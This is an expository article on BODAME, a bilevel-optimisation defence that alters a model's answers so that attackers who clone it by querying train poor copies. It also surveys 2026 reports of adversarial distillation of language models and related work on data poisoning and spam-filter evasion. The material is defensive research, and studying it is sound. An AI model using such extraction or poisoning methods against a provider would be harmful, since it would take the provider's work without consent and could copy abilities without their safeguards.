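# Bilevel optimisation of defences against attackers who fit a model

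## Copying a model through its answers, and problems with an optimisation inside them

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its answers. A company that has trained a model usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access. A customer sends an input, called a query, and the servers return the model's answer. Anyone who collects enough pairs of query and answer, called the attacker, can train a second model, called the clone, to respond in the same way. For instance, an attacker could clone a lender's credit-scoring model by submitting a few thousand invented applicants and recording the scores, without ever seeing the lender's loan records or the inside of the model.

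One defence is to alter the model's answers so that they still serve honest customers but make poor training data. To choose the alteration well, the defender has to predict what an attacker would learn from the altered answers. Because training is itself an optimisation, the defender faces a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. *BODAME* (Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021) formulates the defence against extraction this way.

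### What the attacker wants to copy

A clone's fidelity is its agreement with the original model's outputs, right or wrong, and its accuracy is its agreement with the correct answers. Suppose a served model classifies 100 test images and gets 90 right. A clone that repeats all 100 answers, including the ten mistakes, has perfect fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. Another clone might also get 90 right but make its ten mistakes on different images, so it is as accurate as the original but disagrees with it on 20 images. Mori and colleagues assume an attacker who aims for fidelity, a term they take from a 2020 paper by Jagielski and colleagues.

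Copying a language model through its answers is usually called distillation. A developer collects prompts, has a strong model (the teacher) respond to them, and trains another model (the student, or clone) on the resulting pairs. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the student learns especially well when the teacher writes out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, because these show it how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Much distillation is legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions for release. Companies call distillation "adversarial" or "illicit" when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

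A lab that distils a rival's language model presumably wants capability. It gains nothing from reproducing the model's errors or turns of phrase, so it cares more about accuracy than fidelity. But the bilevel formulation scores a defence by how much the clone's answers differ from the original's, and as the image example shows, a clone can differ on a fifth of its answers without being any worse.

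### Why providers object

The older worries are commercial. Mori and colleagues point out that customers may stop paying for a service once they can run a copy themselves, and that the attacker may open a competing service. A clone also makes other attacks easier, such as finding inputs that fool the original model.

In 2026, three companies that sell access to large language models reported attempts to copy their models. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen and mitigated frequent extraction attacks by private companies around the world, which it classed as corporate espionage. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting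 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first visible in early July, to extract the "protected reasoning" of the company's models, which is the working that OpenAI withholds from users.

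Providers object to such copying on safety as well as commercial grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, raises the concern in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student trained on a model's answers may acquire the model's abilities without its restraints. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation from a frontier model could help a student towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects.

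These figures come from the accusers, who have a commercial interest in the matter, and they count what left the servers, not how much the clones gained. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, recount that accusations against DeepSeek in early 2025 drew a rebuttal and later resurfaced. They add that nobody outside knows what training procedures the real attackers use. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in restrictions. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI already call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. The dispute affects how much a defence is worth, but whether a defence can work is a separate, more technical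 question.

### Kinds of defence

A provider can try to detect the attacker's queries, but a single query rarely reveals an attacker. Anthropic quotes a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider can also limit access through usage quotas, identity checks and account closures. It can add a statistical watermark to its outputs, which helps it recognise afterwards that someone has trained on them but does not hinder the training. It can also alter its answers. Researchers proposed rounding classifiers' scores or adding noise to them, and several language model providers now return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace.

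Providers combine these measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes layers of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent.

Bilevel optimisation is a way of choosing the alteration in the last kind of defence. Any alteration can hurt honest users, because they often want the same thing as attackers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof and an attacker who asks for the same proof as training data. If the provider leaves out steps, the proof is less useful to both. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses only for suspected distillers, which spares other customers to the extent that the suspicion is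 accurate. Mori and colleagues take the harder case, in which the provider gives everyone the same altered model, called the surrogate. The surrogate must stay close to the true model for honest users while misleading the attacker's training. Anthropic stated much the same aims in February, when it said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers.

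### Training as minimisation

We need a few terms from optimisation to state those aims exactly. A loss function gives a pair of answers a number that grows as the answers move apart. Under the squared loss, $l(y,y')=(y-y')^2$, the answers 5 and 3 have a loss of 4.

Training a model means choosing its adjustable numbers, or parameters, so that the loss over a set of examples is as small as possible. Take a very simple clone, $h_w(x)=wx$, with one parameter $w$. Suppose that the served model answered 2 to the query $x=1$, and 3 to the query $x=2$. The total loss is

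$$(w-2)^2+(2w-3)^2=5w^2-16w+13,$$

which is smallest at $w=1.6$, where it equals 0.2. The notation "arg min" refers to the minimising choice, here 1.6, and "min" to the smallest value, here 0.2. No choice of $w$ brings the loss to zero, because no straight line through the origin passes through both answers.

In practice some queries are more common than others. A probability distribution gives how often each input occurs, and an expectation is an average weighted by those frequencies. The expression $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[l(f(X),h(X))]$ is the average loss between models $f$ and $h$ on inputs $X$ that follow the distribution $Q$. If three queries in four are $x=1$ and the rest are $x=2$, the expected loss of the clone with $w=1.6$ is $0.75\times0.16+0.25\times0.04=0.13$. The best choice is then no longer 1.6 but $w=12/7$, about 1.71, which fits the more common query better and the rarer one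 worse. The served model's answers have not changed, so what a clone learns depends on which queries the attacker sends as well as on the answers.

The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs that can occur. For the roll of a die, it is the whole numbers from 1 to 6. The exact definition is the smallest closed set that has probability one. Inputs outside the support carry no weight in the expectation, so errors there do not affect the training loss. The clone with $w=1.6$ outputs 8 for the query $x=5$ only because its formula is a straight line. The attacker never queried the served model at 5, so the true answer there could be anything.

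The difficulty of minimising a function depends largely on its shape. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, as with $x^2$ or the training loss above. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and a global minimum has no lower point anywhere. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, so a procedure that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a worse minimum. The function $3x^4-4x^3-12x^2$ is nonconvex, with a local minimum of $-5$ at $x=-1$ and a global minimum of $-32$ at $x=2$. A search that starts from $x=-2$ and takes small downhill steps will stop at $x=-1$. The training losses of neural networks are generally nonconvex.

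Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, but convexity gives no such guarantee for maxima. For example, on the interval from $-1$ to 2, $x^2$ has a local maximum of 1 at the left end and a global maximum of 4 at the right. A defender who tries to increase a clone's squared error faces this kind of maximisation problem.

### A seller and a buyer

In a bilevel optimisation problem, two parties choose in turn, whereas in ordinary optimisation one party makes one choice. The leader commits first, and the follower sees the leader's choice and then picks its own best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

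Suppose the leader is a seller who posts a price of $p$ euros a unit for a good that costs 2 euros a unit to supply. The follower is a buyer who values $q$ units at $10q-q^2/2$ euros, so each further unit is worth a little less than the one before. The buyer chooses $q$ to maximise that value minus the bill $pq$, which gives $q=10-p$ for any price up to 10 euros. The seller's profit is $(p-2)q$. A seller who knows how the buyer will respond replaces $q$ with $10-p$ and maximises $(p-2)(10-p)$. The best price is 6 euros, at which the buyer takes 4 units and the profit is 16 euros.

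Suppose instead that the seller notices sales of 4 units at a price of 6 and treats the 4 as fixed. The seller would then expect a profit of 28 at a price of 9, but the buyer takes only one unit at that price, so the profit is 7. The seller can choose only the price, and the quantity is always the buyer's best response to it. Selling 10 units at a price of 10 would earn a profit of 80, but the buyer buys nothing at that price.

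The leader may have constraints too. If a regulator caps the price at 5, the seller charges 5, sells 5 units and earns 15. The cap limits which prices the seller can choose, and the buyer's response determines how much the seller earns at each price.

With $u$ for the leader's choice and $v$ for the follower's, the general form is

$$\max_{u}\;F(u,v^*(u))\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^*(u)=\arg\min_{v}\,G(u,v),\qquad C(u)\le 0.$$

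The leader maximises $F$, the follower minimises $G$, and $C$ expresses the leader's constraint. In the example, $F$ is the profit, $G$ is the bill minus the value of the goods, and $C$ is $p-5$. The equals sign in the middle is valid only if the follower has exactly one best choice, as this buyer does.

A bilevel problem can be hard to solve even when the follower's part is easy. Suppose we remove the price cap and add a second buyer, who takes $20-4p$ units at prices below 5 and none above. Each buyer still solves a simple problem with one solution, but the seller's profit now has two peaks, 20 at a price of 4 and 16 at a price of 6, and falls to 15 at a price of 5. A seller who starts at 6 and tries small changes will stay there, because each one lowers the profit.

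The calculation also depends on the seller knowing $G$. If the first buyer is again the only buyer but in fact values the goods at $8q-q^2/2$, the true response is $8-p$. A seller who charges 6 then sells 2 units and earns 8, half the calculated amount. A price of 5 would have earned 9.

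## Writing the attacker's training as a constraint

In a defence against extraction, the defender takes the seller's place and the attacker takes the buyer's. The defender commits to a surrogate, and the attacker then trains a clone on the surrogate's answers. Mori and colleagues write the defender's problem as

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\theta}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[l_o(f(X),h_{w^*(\theta)}(X))\big]\\
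\text{subject to}\quad & w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[l_a(g_\theta(X),h_w(X))\big],\\
& \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[l_c(f(X),g_\theta(X))\big]\le\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $f$ is the true model, $g_\theta$ is the surrogate with parameters $\theta$, and $h_w$ is the clone with parameters $w$. Honest users' inputs follow the distribution $Q$, and the attacker's queries follow $P$. Mori and colleagues call this the expected form of BODAME because it averages over distributions rather than samples.

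### The problem line by line

The top line is the damage, which is the clone's average disagreement with the true model on the inputs that honest users send. The defender wants it to be large. The surrogate does not appear in this line, so $\theta$ affects the damage only by changing what the attacker learns. In the seller's profit, $(p-2)q$, the price has a direct effect as well as an effect through the buyer's response. A defender who treated the clone as fixed would conclude that all surrogates are equally good.

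In the middle line, the attacker trains the clone by picking the $w$ that brings it as close as possible to the surrogate on the attacker's own queries. The general definition in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) allows the leader to count only on optimal responses by the follower, so here the clone must be the best fit to the surrogate. Writing this with an equals sign assumes, as before, that there is only one best fit.

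The last line is the fidelity constraint, which caps the surrogate's average disagreement with the true model on honest users' inputs at the budget $\varepsilon$. A budget of zero forces the surrogate to match the true model on everything honest users send. A larger budget gives the defender more surrogates to choose from, but honest users get worse answers.

The defender controls only $\theta$ and the attacker controls only $w$. Everything else, including $P$, is fixed in advance, so this attacker does not choose queries in response to the defence. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) gives the attacker more freedom. It studies services that predict costs and return the lowest-cost decision, such as which items to display to a customer. The provider commits to a way of answering, and the attacker then chooses a learning procedure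 and picks each query based on earlier answers. The paper also scores the defender's two aims separately, using the attacker's prediction error and the extra cost of the altered decisions, whereas BODAME maximises one and caps the other.

BODAME has three losses because the clone's errors, the attacker's training and the service to honest users may need to be measured differently. Suppose that customers of the lender from the introduction care only whether a score meets the threshold for a loan. Then $l_c$ can be 1 when the surrogate puts an applicant on the wrong side of the threshold and 0 otherwise, while the attacker fits the raw scores with a squared loss $l_a$. The surrogate could shift many scores without harming customers, as long as none crossed the threshold. In their experiments, Mori and colleagues use the squared loss for all three, adding a penalty on complicated clones in one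 version of the attacker's training.

The formulation uses two distributions because an attacker's queries may differ from ordinary traffic. For example, an attacker who sends invented applicants to the lender will not match the mix of people who apply for loans. The damage still uses $Q$, the distribution of ordinary traffic, because a clone that fails only on inputs nobody sends is still a good substitute for the original service.

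### One surrogate, two constraints

The surrogate appears in both constraints, so a single change to it can affect the attacker's training and the honest users' service at once. A small example shows how. Suppose that there are three possible inputs, 1, 2 and 3, and that the true model doubles its input. Honest users send 1 and 2 equally often. The attacker sends 2 and 3 equally often and fits a clone of the form $h_w(x)=wx$. All losses are squared, and the surrogate may give any answer to any input. The attacker's best fit is then

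$$w^*=\frac{2g(2)+3g(3)}{13},$$

and the damage is $2.5\,(w^*-2)^2$. The table gives the results for six surrogates, beginning with the true model itself.

| Surrogate's answers to 1, 2 and 3 | Honest users' average loss | Clone's $w$ | Attacker's training loss | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 2.15 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 2, 4, 7 | 0 | 2.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
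| 2, 6, 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2, 1, 8 | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 0 |

Raising the answer to input 1 hurts honest users but doesn't affect the clone, because the attacker never queries that input. Raising the answer to input 2 uses some of the fidelity budget and also shifts the clone, though it damages the clone far less than it hurts honest users. Raising the answer to input 3 doesn't affect honest users, so in this example the defender could raise it without limit. Mori and colleagues prove two theorems about how much the overlap between $P$ and $Q$ matters.

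The surrogate that outputs 2, 1 and 8 is the worst of the six for honest users, yet it does no damage to the attacker's clone. Its errors of $-3$ at input 2 and $+2$ at input 3 cancel in the attacker's fit, so the clone matches the true model exactly. Random noise that averages to zero tends to cancel in the same way once the attacker has enough queries. To do damage, the defender has to know how the attacker's training combines the errors, which the middle line of the problem specifies.

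A real surrogate is less flexible than a table of answers. Each parameter of a neural network affects the output for many inputs, so a change meant for the attacker's queries usually alters some honest users' answers too.

### What the defender has to know

To compute $w^*(\theta)$, the defender must be able to carry out the attacker's training in advance. The expected problem requires the attacker's loss, the class of models from which the attacker picks a clone, and the distribution $P$, and the two versions that Mori and colleagues actually solve require more.

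In the version where the best clone has an exact formula, the defender knows the attacker's loss, the form of the clone, the weight on the penalty for complicated clones, and every query. The other version covers neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from initial parameters and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. In that version, the defender also knows the initial parameters, the number of steps, the queries in each batch, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

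Mori and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more than earlier work did. Rounding a model's output, for example, requires only the query being answered. They justify this by saying that such assumptions "seem inevitable in the adversarial setting" and that examining this case helps clarify the limits of defence.

The point about limits is stronger than the point about inevitability. A defender who knows less about the attacker still has to choose from the same surrogates under the same fidelity budget, and so cannot do more damage to that attacker than a fully informed defender could. If full knowledge yields little damage, the defence will not work for any defender. But large damage under full knowledge does not guarantee large damage when the defender has to guess. On inevitability, the defender does need some description of the attacker to write the middle line, but it need not be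 exact.

Real defenders have to guess, because they typically know neither the attack strategy nor the clone's architecture, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Defences for language models commonly use a proxy student in place of the attacker's model. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Distillation Game* that the defender can optimise against this proxy, which usually takes much less compute to run than the teacher, in the hope that what helps the proxy learn also helps the real student.

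Mori and colleagues relax one of their listed assumptions, that the defender knows the attacker's exact queries. In a wine-quality prediction task, they computed a surrogate once and then trained 50 more clones, each on 300 new queries. The new clones' errors were almost the same as those of the clone in the original calculation. Ten repetitions with 768 new queries on images of handwritten digits gave a similar result. A defender may therefore need to know only the distribution of the queries. The wine test was mild, however, because the new queries were the attacker's existing data with fresh random noise added. In both tests, the attacker also used the model and training settings that the defender had assumed.

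### Other problems with a leader and a follower

Researchers in machine-learning security use bilevel problems for several other contests, in which the leader and the follower do different things.

| Problem | Leader | Follower | What the follower chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction defence (BODAME) | Defender, who picks a surrogate | Attacker | The clone's parameters |
| Adversarial training | Defender, who trains a classifier | Attacker | Small changes to the classifier's inputs |
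| Poisoning | Attacker, who alters training data | Victim | The parameters of the victim's model |
| Classification game | Defender, who trains a filter | Attacker | New data, such as spam emails |

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for inputs that someone has doctored, such as a photograph with changes too small to see that make the classifier name the wrong object. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, set it out with a named leader and follower. In its most common form, the leader picks the parameters $\theta$ of a classifier $c_\theta$ to solve

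$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(c_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell\big(c_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label for the input $x_i$, and the follower may change each input by at most $r$. This follower trains nothing. The attack also splits into a separate small problem for each input, whereas an extraction attacker fits one clone to all the answers together, so that errors in different answers can reinforce or cancel one another.

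Poisoning means tampering with the data on which someone else will train. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, make the attacker the leader, who picks the altered data, and write the victim's training as a constraint. One of their examples uses the number of days Lake Mendota was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the record falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to hide this trend while altering the numbers as little as possible. If the attacker measures the alteration by the sum of the squared changes, the best attack spreads small changes over the record. If the attacker uses the sum of the absolute changes instead, the best attack changes a single year.

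The mathematics is very close to BODAME's. The surrogate's answers are the attacker's training data, so the defender is in effect poisoning that data. However, Mei and Zhu's attacker is penalised for every change to the training data, while BODAME's defender is penalised only for changes that honest users see. In the example with three inputs, answering 7 instead of 6 at input 3 incurred no penalty. Mei and Zhu's attacker also steers the victim towards a chosen model, whereas BODAME's defender drives the clone away from the true one. Mei and Zhu assume full knowledge of the follower's training, which they call a strong assumption that serves as a starting point for understanding optimal attacks.

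In classification games, the follower writes new data to get past a filter. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, let the defender move first because a spammer can usually test emails against a filter that is already running. Other researchers let the attacker lead or have both sides move at once. In Benfield and colleagues' model, the follower picks a distribution of data by choosing the settings of a random generator that produces the emails, whereas in BODAME the attacker's distribution is fixed.

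If the follower has too much freedom, the leader may train against unrealistic attacks. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) trained a simple filter to catch an email that warned the reader of a compromised account. They then scored two attempts to evade it, where a lower score means more successful evasion. A reworded warning scored 0.869, and a string of meaningless letters scored 0.443. A follower who cares only about evasion would therefore send the gibberish, which would defraud nobody, and the defender would train a filter against emails that no spammer writes. To prevent this, Benfield and colleagues require the new email to stay similar to the original. They measure the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the two texts, where 1 means identical direction. The reworded warning scored 0.992 and the gibberish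 0.735, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes the gibberish. BODAME also depends on a realistic follower, because a surrogate that exploits a quirk of the assumed training may have no effect on an attacker who trains differently.

### When a bilevel problem becomes a min-max problem

Some bilevel problems have a simpler form. Suppose that the follower minimises exactly the quantity that the leader maximises, so that $G=F$ in the general notation. Then $F(u,v^*(u))$ is just the smallest value of $F$ that the follower can reach, and the problem becomes

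$$\max_u\min_v F(u,v).$$

This is a min-max problem, in which one player minimises an objective that the other maximises. Such a game is called zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Standard adversarial training is an example. Abolfazli, Sharifi and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization*, note that the bilevel form equals the usual min-max form when the attack's objective is the negative of the training loss.

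The seller and the buyer are not opponents of this kind, because both gain at the seller's best price, where the buyer gets goods worth 32 euros for 24. If the seller assumed that the buyer only wanted to minimise the seller's profit, it would expect the buyer to buy nothing at any price above cost, and the best achievable profit would be zero. Benfield and colleagues (2024) recount a similar objection by Brückner and Scheffer to zero-sum models of email fraud. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not simply the reverse of the filter's objective of sorting emails correctly.

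In BODAME, the attacker minimises the clone's distance from the surrogate, while the defender maximises the clone's distance from the true model. The two distances would be different quantities even if $P$ equalled $Q$ and all three losses were the same. Rewriting the problem in min-max form therefore changes its meaning, whichever objective is kept.

Suppose first that the attacker minimised the damage itself. The defender's problem would be

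$$\max_\theta\min_w \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[l_o(f(X),h_w(X))],$$

and $\theta$ does not occur in it. The attacker would pick the clone closest to the true model whatever the surrogate answered. But an attacker who could do this would already have the true model's answers, and there would be nothing left to defend. A defence is possible only because the attacker has to aim at the surrogate.

A defender who maximised the attacker's training loss would look for a surrogate that is hard to fit, which is not the same as one that misleads. In the example with three inputs, the answers 2, 1 and 8 leave the attacker with a training loss of 6.5 and a perfect clone, while the answers 2, 6 and 9 give a training loss of zero and do damage of 2.5. With a large enough fidelity budget, this defender would prefer the first set of answers, which does no damage. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*,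 start from a bilevel problem that compares the clone with the true model, then train with a min-max version that compares the clone with the surrogate.

A min-max form can still be reasonable if both players care about the same number. Allouah and colleagues assign each text that a language model releases a value representing how much it would help a student learn. The teacher minimises the average value of the texts it releases, subject to staying close to the original model, and the student maximises the same average by giving more weight to the useful texts. The student's training does not appear as a constraint, because the value summarises its effect. The result therefore depends on how well the value predicts what a student would learn.

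### A zero-sum game that stops being one

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the usual way of computing adversarial training gives one player the wrong objective. Adversarial training still seems to be the clearest case of pure opposition, since the attacker wants the classifier to err and the defender does not.

The classification error jumps between 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it has no slope for a gradient method to follow. Researchers therefore replace it with a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With logarithms to base 2, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound is useful to a defender, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error at zero.

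Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outcomes of an attack on a classifier with ten classes. In outcome A, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. In outcome B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The attack succeeds only in B, where the classifier picks the wrong class. But the cross-entropy is about 3.18 in A and 1.03 in B, so an attacker who maximises it will choose A.

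They solve this by giving the attacker a different objective, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This difference is positive exactly when the classifier errs. It is $-0.01$ in A and $0.02$ in B, so the attacker now chooses B. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, so the two objectives are no longer opposites and the problem has to stay in bilevel form.

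Robey and colleagues tested the change on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In ordinary adversarial training with a ten-step attack, accuracy on attacked images peaked at 46.7 per cent and fell to 39.9 per cent by the end of training. With the separate objectives and the same number of steps, the peak was no higher, at 45.7 per cent, but there was almost no decline, and accuracy ended at 45.4 per cent. The attacker's new objective also worked well by itself. On nine leading robust classifiers, a 30-step attack using it gave accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks with 100 steps each.

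In adversarial training, the attacker's and defender's aims are directly opposed if the objective is the error itself, but not if a smooth loss replaces it. In extraction, their aims are not directly opposed even without that replacement, because the attacker never sees the true model. In both cases, a min-max calculation can optimise the defence against an attacker who behaves differently from a real one.

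Keeping the objectives separate makes the problem harder to solve. *Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (2021) compares lower bounds on the work that the two kinds of problem require. In a favourable case, where the follower's loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\mu$, the bound for bilevel problems is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, which is 10 when $\mu=0.01$. BODAME is a less favourable case, because the defender's maximisation may have several local maxima.

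## When the fidelity constraint leaves room for a defence

Mori and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases of BODAME without computing a surrogate. If the attacker's queries cover the same inputs as honest users' and the attacker can copy the surrogate exactly, the damage cannot exceed the fidelity budget $\varepsilon$. If the attacker queries only inputs that honest users never send, the defender can, under some further assumptions, do unlimited damage without changing any honest user's answer. Real attackers rarely match either case, so the assumptions behind each proof matter.

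### Equal supports: damage within the budget

Theorem 1 makes four assumptions:

- The attacker's loss $l_a$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two answers are equal.
- The defender measures damage and fidelity with the same loss, so $l_o=l_c$.
- $P$ and $Q$ have the same support.
- The surrogate and the clone come from the same class of models.

Under these assumptions, the damage is at most $\varepsilon$ for every true model.

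To prove it, take any surrogate $g$ that satisfies the fidelity constraint. Since $g$ is itself one of the clones the attacker could train, the attacker can reach an average loss of zero by choosing $h=g$. Any best-fit clone $h$ must do equally well, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[l_a(g(X),h(X))]=0.$$

A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it equals zero with probability one. The clone therefore gives the surrogate's answer to the attacker's queries with probability one. If it also gives the surrogate's answer to honest users' inputs with probability one, then

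$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[l_o(f(X),h(X))]=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[l_o(f(X),g(X))]=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[l_c(f(X),g(X))]\le\varepsilon.$$

The first step replaces the clone by the surrogate, the second uses $l_o=l_c$, and the third is the fidelity constraint.

The damage equals the surrogate's own error, so the defender can mislead the attacker only by misleading honest users to the same extent. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, use this one-to-one ratio as a break-even line for defences of image classifiers. They argue that a defence that lowers the clone's accuracy by only as much as the service's is no better than deploying a worse model. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, no defence can do better than break even.

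*DistillGuard* (2026) evaluated nine defences for language models and found none that combined strong protection with little loss for honest users. It gives the same explanation as the introduction, that honest users and attackers want the same answers. Theorem 1 is narrower than this argument because it holds only for an attacker who can reproduce the service's answers exactly.

### A gap in the proof

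The proof moves from the attacker's queries to honest users' inputs, and Mori and colleagues justify this step only by the equal supports of the two distributions. Equal supports aren't always enough. Suppose that the attacker's queries are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, while half of the honest users send exactly 0.5 and the rest send inputs spread evenly over the same interval. Both distributions have the support $[0,1]$, but the attacker has probability zero of sending exactly 0.5. A clone that copies the surrogate everywhere except at 0.5 still fits the attacker's data perfectly, but it can give half of the honest users wildly wrong answers.

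This cannot happen if the surrogate and the clone are continuous functions. Two continuous functions that differ at a point also differ in a small region around it. If the point lies in the support of $P$, the attacker's queries fall in that region with positive probability, so the training loss is above zero. Equal supports are also enough when the inputs are discrete, as text prompts are, because every input in the support then has positive probability.

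For other models, the theorem requires the stronger condition that every set of inputs with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. A classifier that returns only its top class is one such model, since its output jumps at the boundary between two classes.

In other respects, the theorem assumes more than its proof requires. The attacker may query more widely than honest users do, as long as the queries cover everything honest users send. The attacker may also use a larger class of models, as long as it contains every possible surrogate. How often the attacker sends each query doesn't matter, because a clone that can match every answer doesn't have to fit some answers worse to fit others better, as the straight line in the introduction does.

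### An example with one slope

Suppose the true model is $f(x)=2x$, the surrogate is $g(x)=\theta x$ and the clone is $h(x)=wx$. All losses are squared errors, and $\varepsilon=0.25$. Honest users' inputs and the attacker's inputs have the same support, and the average of $x^2$ is 1 for both. Honest users' average loss is then $(\theta-2)^2$, so the fidelity constraint allows any $\theta$ from 1.5 to 2.5. The surrogate's answers lie on a line through the origin, so the attacker, who fits such a line, recovers $w=\theta$. The damage is therefore also $(\theta-2)^2$, which is at most 0.25.

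Now suppose the attacker adds a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the square of the clone's parameter $w$. With a penalty weight of 1, the attacker minimises $(w-\theta)^2+w^2$, which gives $w=\theta/2$ and damage $(\theta/2-2)^2$.

| Surrogate's slope $\theta$ | Honest users' average loss | Damage without the penalty | Damage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the true model) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
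| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

Theorem 1 does not cover the penalised attacker, whose training objective is above zero even when the clone equals the surrogate. The damage is 1.5625, more than six times the budget. Most of it comes from the attacker's own penalty, which causes damage of 1 even when the defender serves the true model. The surrogate adds the other 0.5625, which is more than twice the budget.

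The surrogate does this by increasing an error the clone already makes. Without a defence, the clone's slope is 1 instead of 2. Lowering $\theta$ by 0.5 lowers the clone's slope by only 0.25, but this increases the error from 1 to 1.25 and the squared error from 1 to about 1.56. Raising $\theta$ to 2.5 instead corrects part of the attacker's error and makes the clone better than it would be without a defence. A defender who doesn't know about the penalty has no reason to prefer 1.5 to 2.5.

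Penalties of this kind are common because they help when training data are scarce or noisy. In the version of BODAME that Mori and colleagues solve exactly, the attacker uses a ridge penalty, so the damage can exceed $\varepsilon$ even when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

### When damage and fidelity use different losses

The assumption that $l_o=l_c$ matters too. If $l_c$ counts only wrong loan decisions, the lender's surrogate can shift scores without losing fidelity, as long as no applicant crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 600 and the surrogate adds 20 points to every score of 600 or more. An exact clone of the surrogate adds the same points. If 70 per cent of applicants score at least 600 and $l_o$ is the squared loss, the damage is $0.7\times400=280$, even with a budget of zero.

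This number is large, but the clone makes the same loan decisions as the true model. It is inadequate only for an attacker who needs the scores themselves, perhaps to set interest rates. Different losses therefore leave room for a useful defence only if honest users and the attacker want different things from the answers.

### Separate supports: unlimited damage

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case and shows that the damage has no upper limit, even with a fidelity budget of zero. It applies when the inputs and answers are real numbers and $l_o$ and $l_c$ are squared losses. Honest users' inputs have support $[a,b]$ and the attacker's queries have support $[c,d]$, with $b\le c$, so the two intervals share at most an endpoint. Neither distribution gives any single point positive probability. The true model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in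 the input. The attacker's class of models contains exactly the $L$-Lipschitz functions, while the surrogate may be any function.

Mori and colleagues' proof integrates the clone's error over $[c,d]$ with respect to $Q$. Honest users send nothing from that interval, so the integral is zero. The theorem is still correct, and a short argument proves it.

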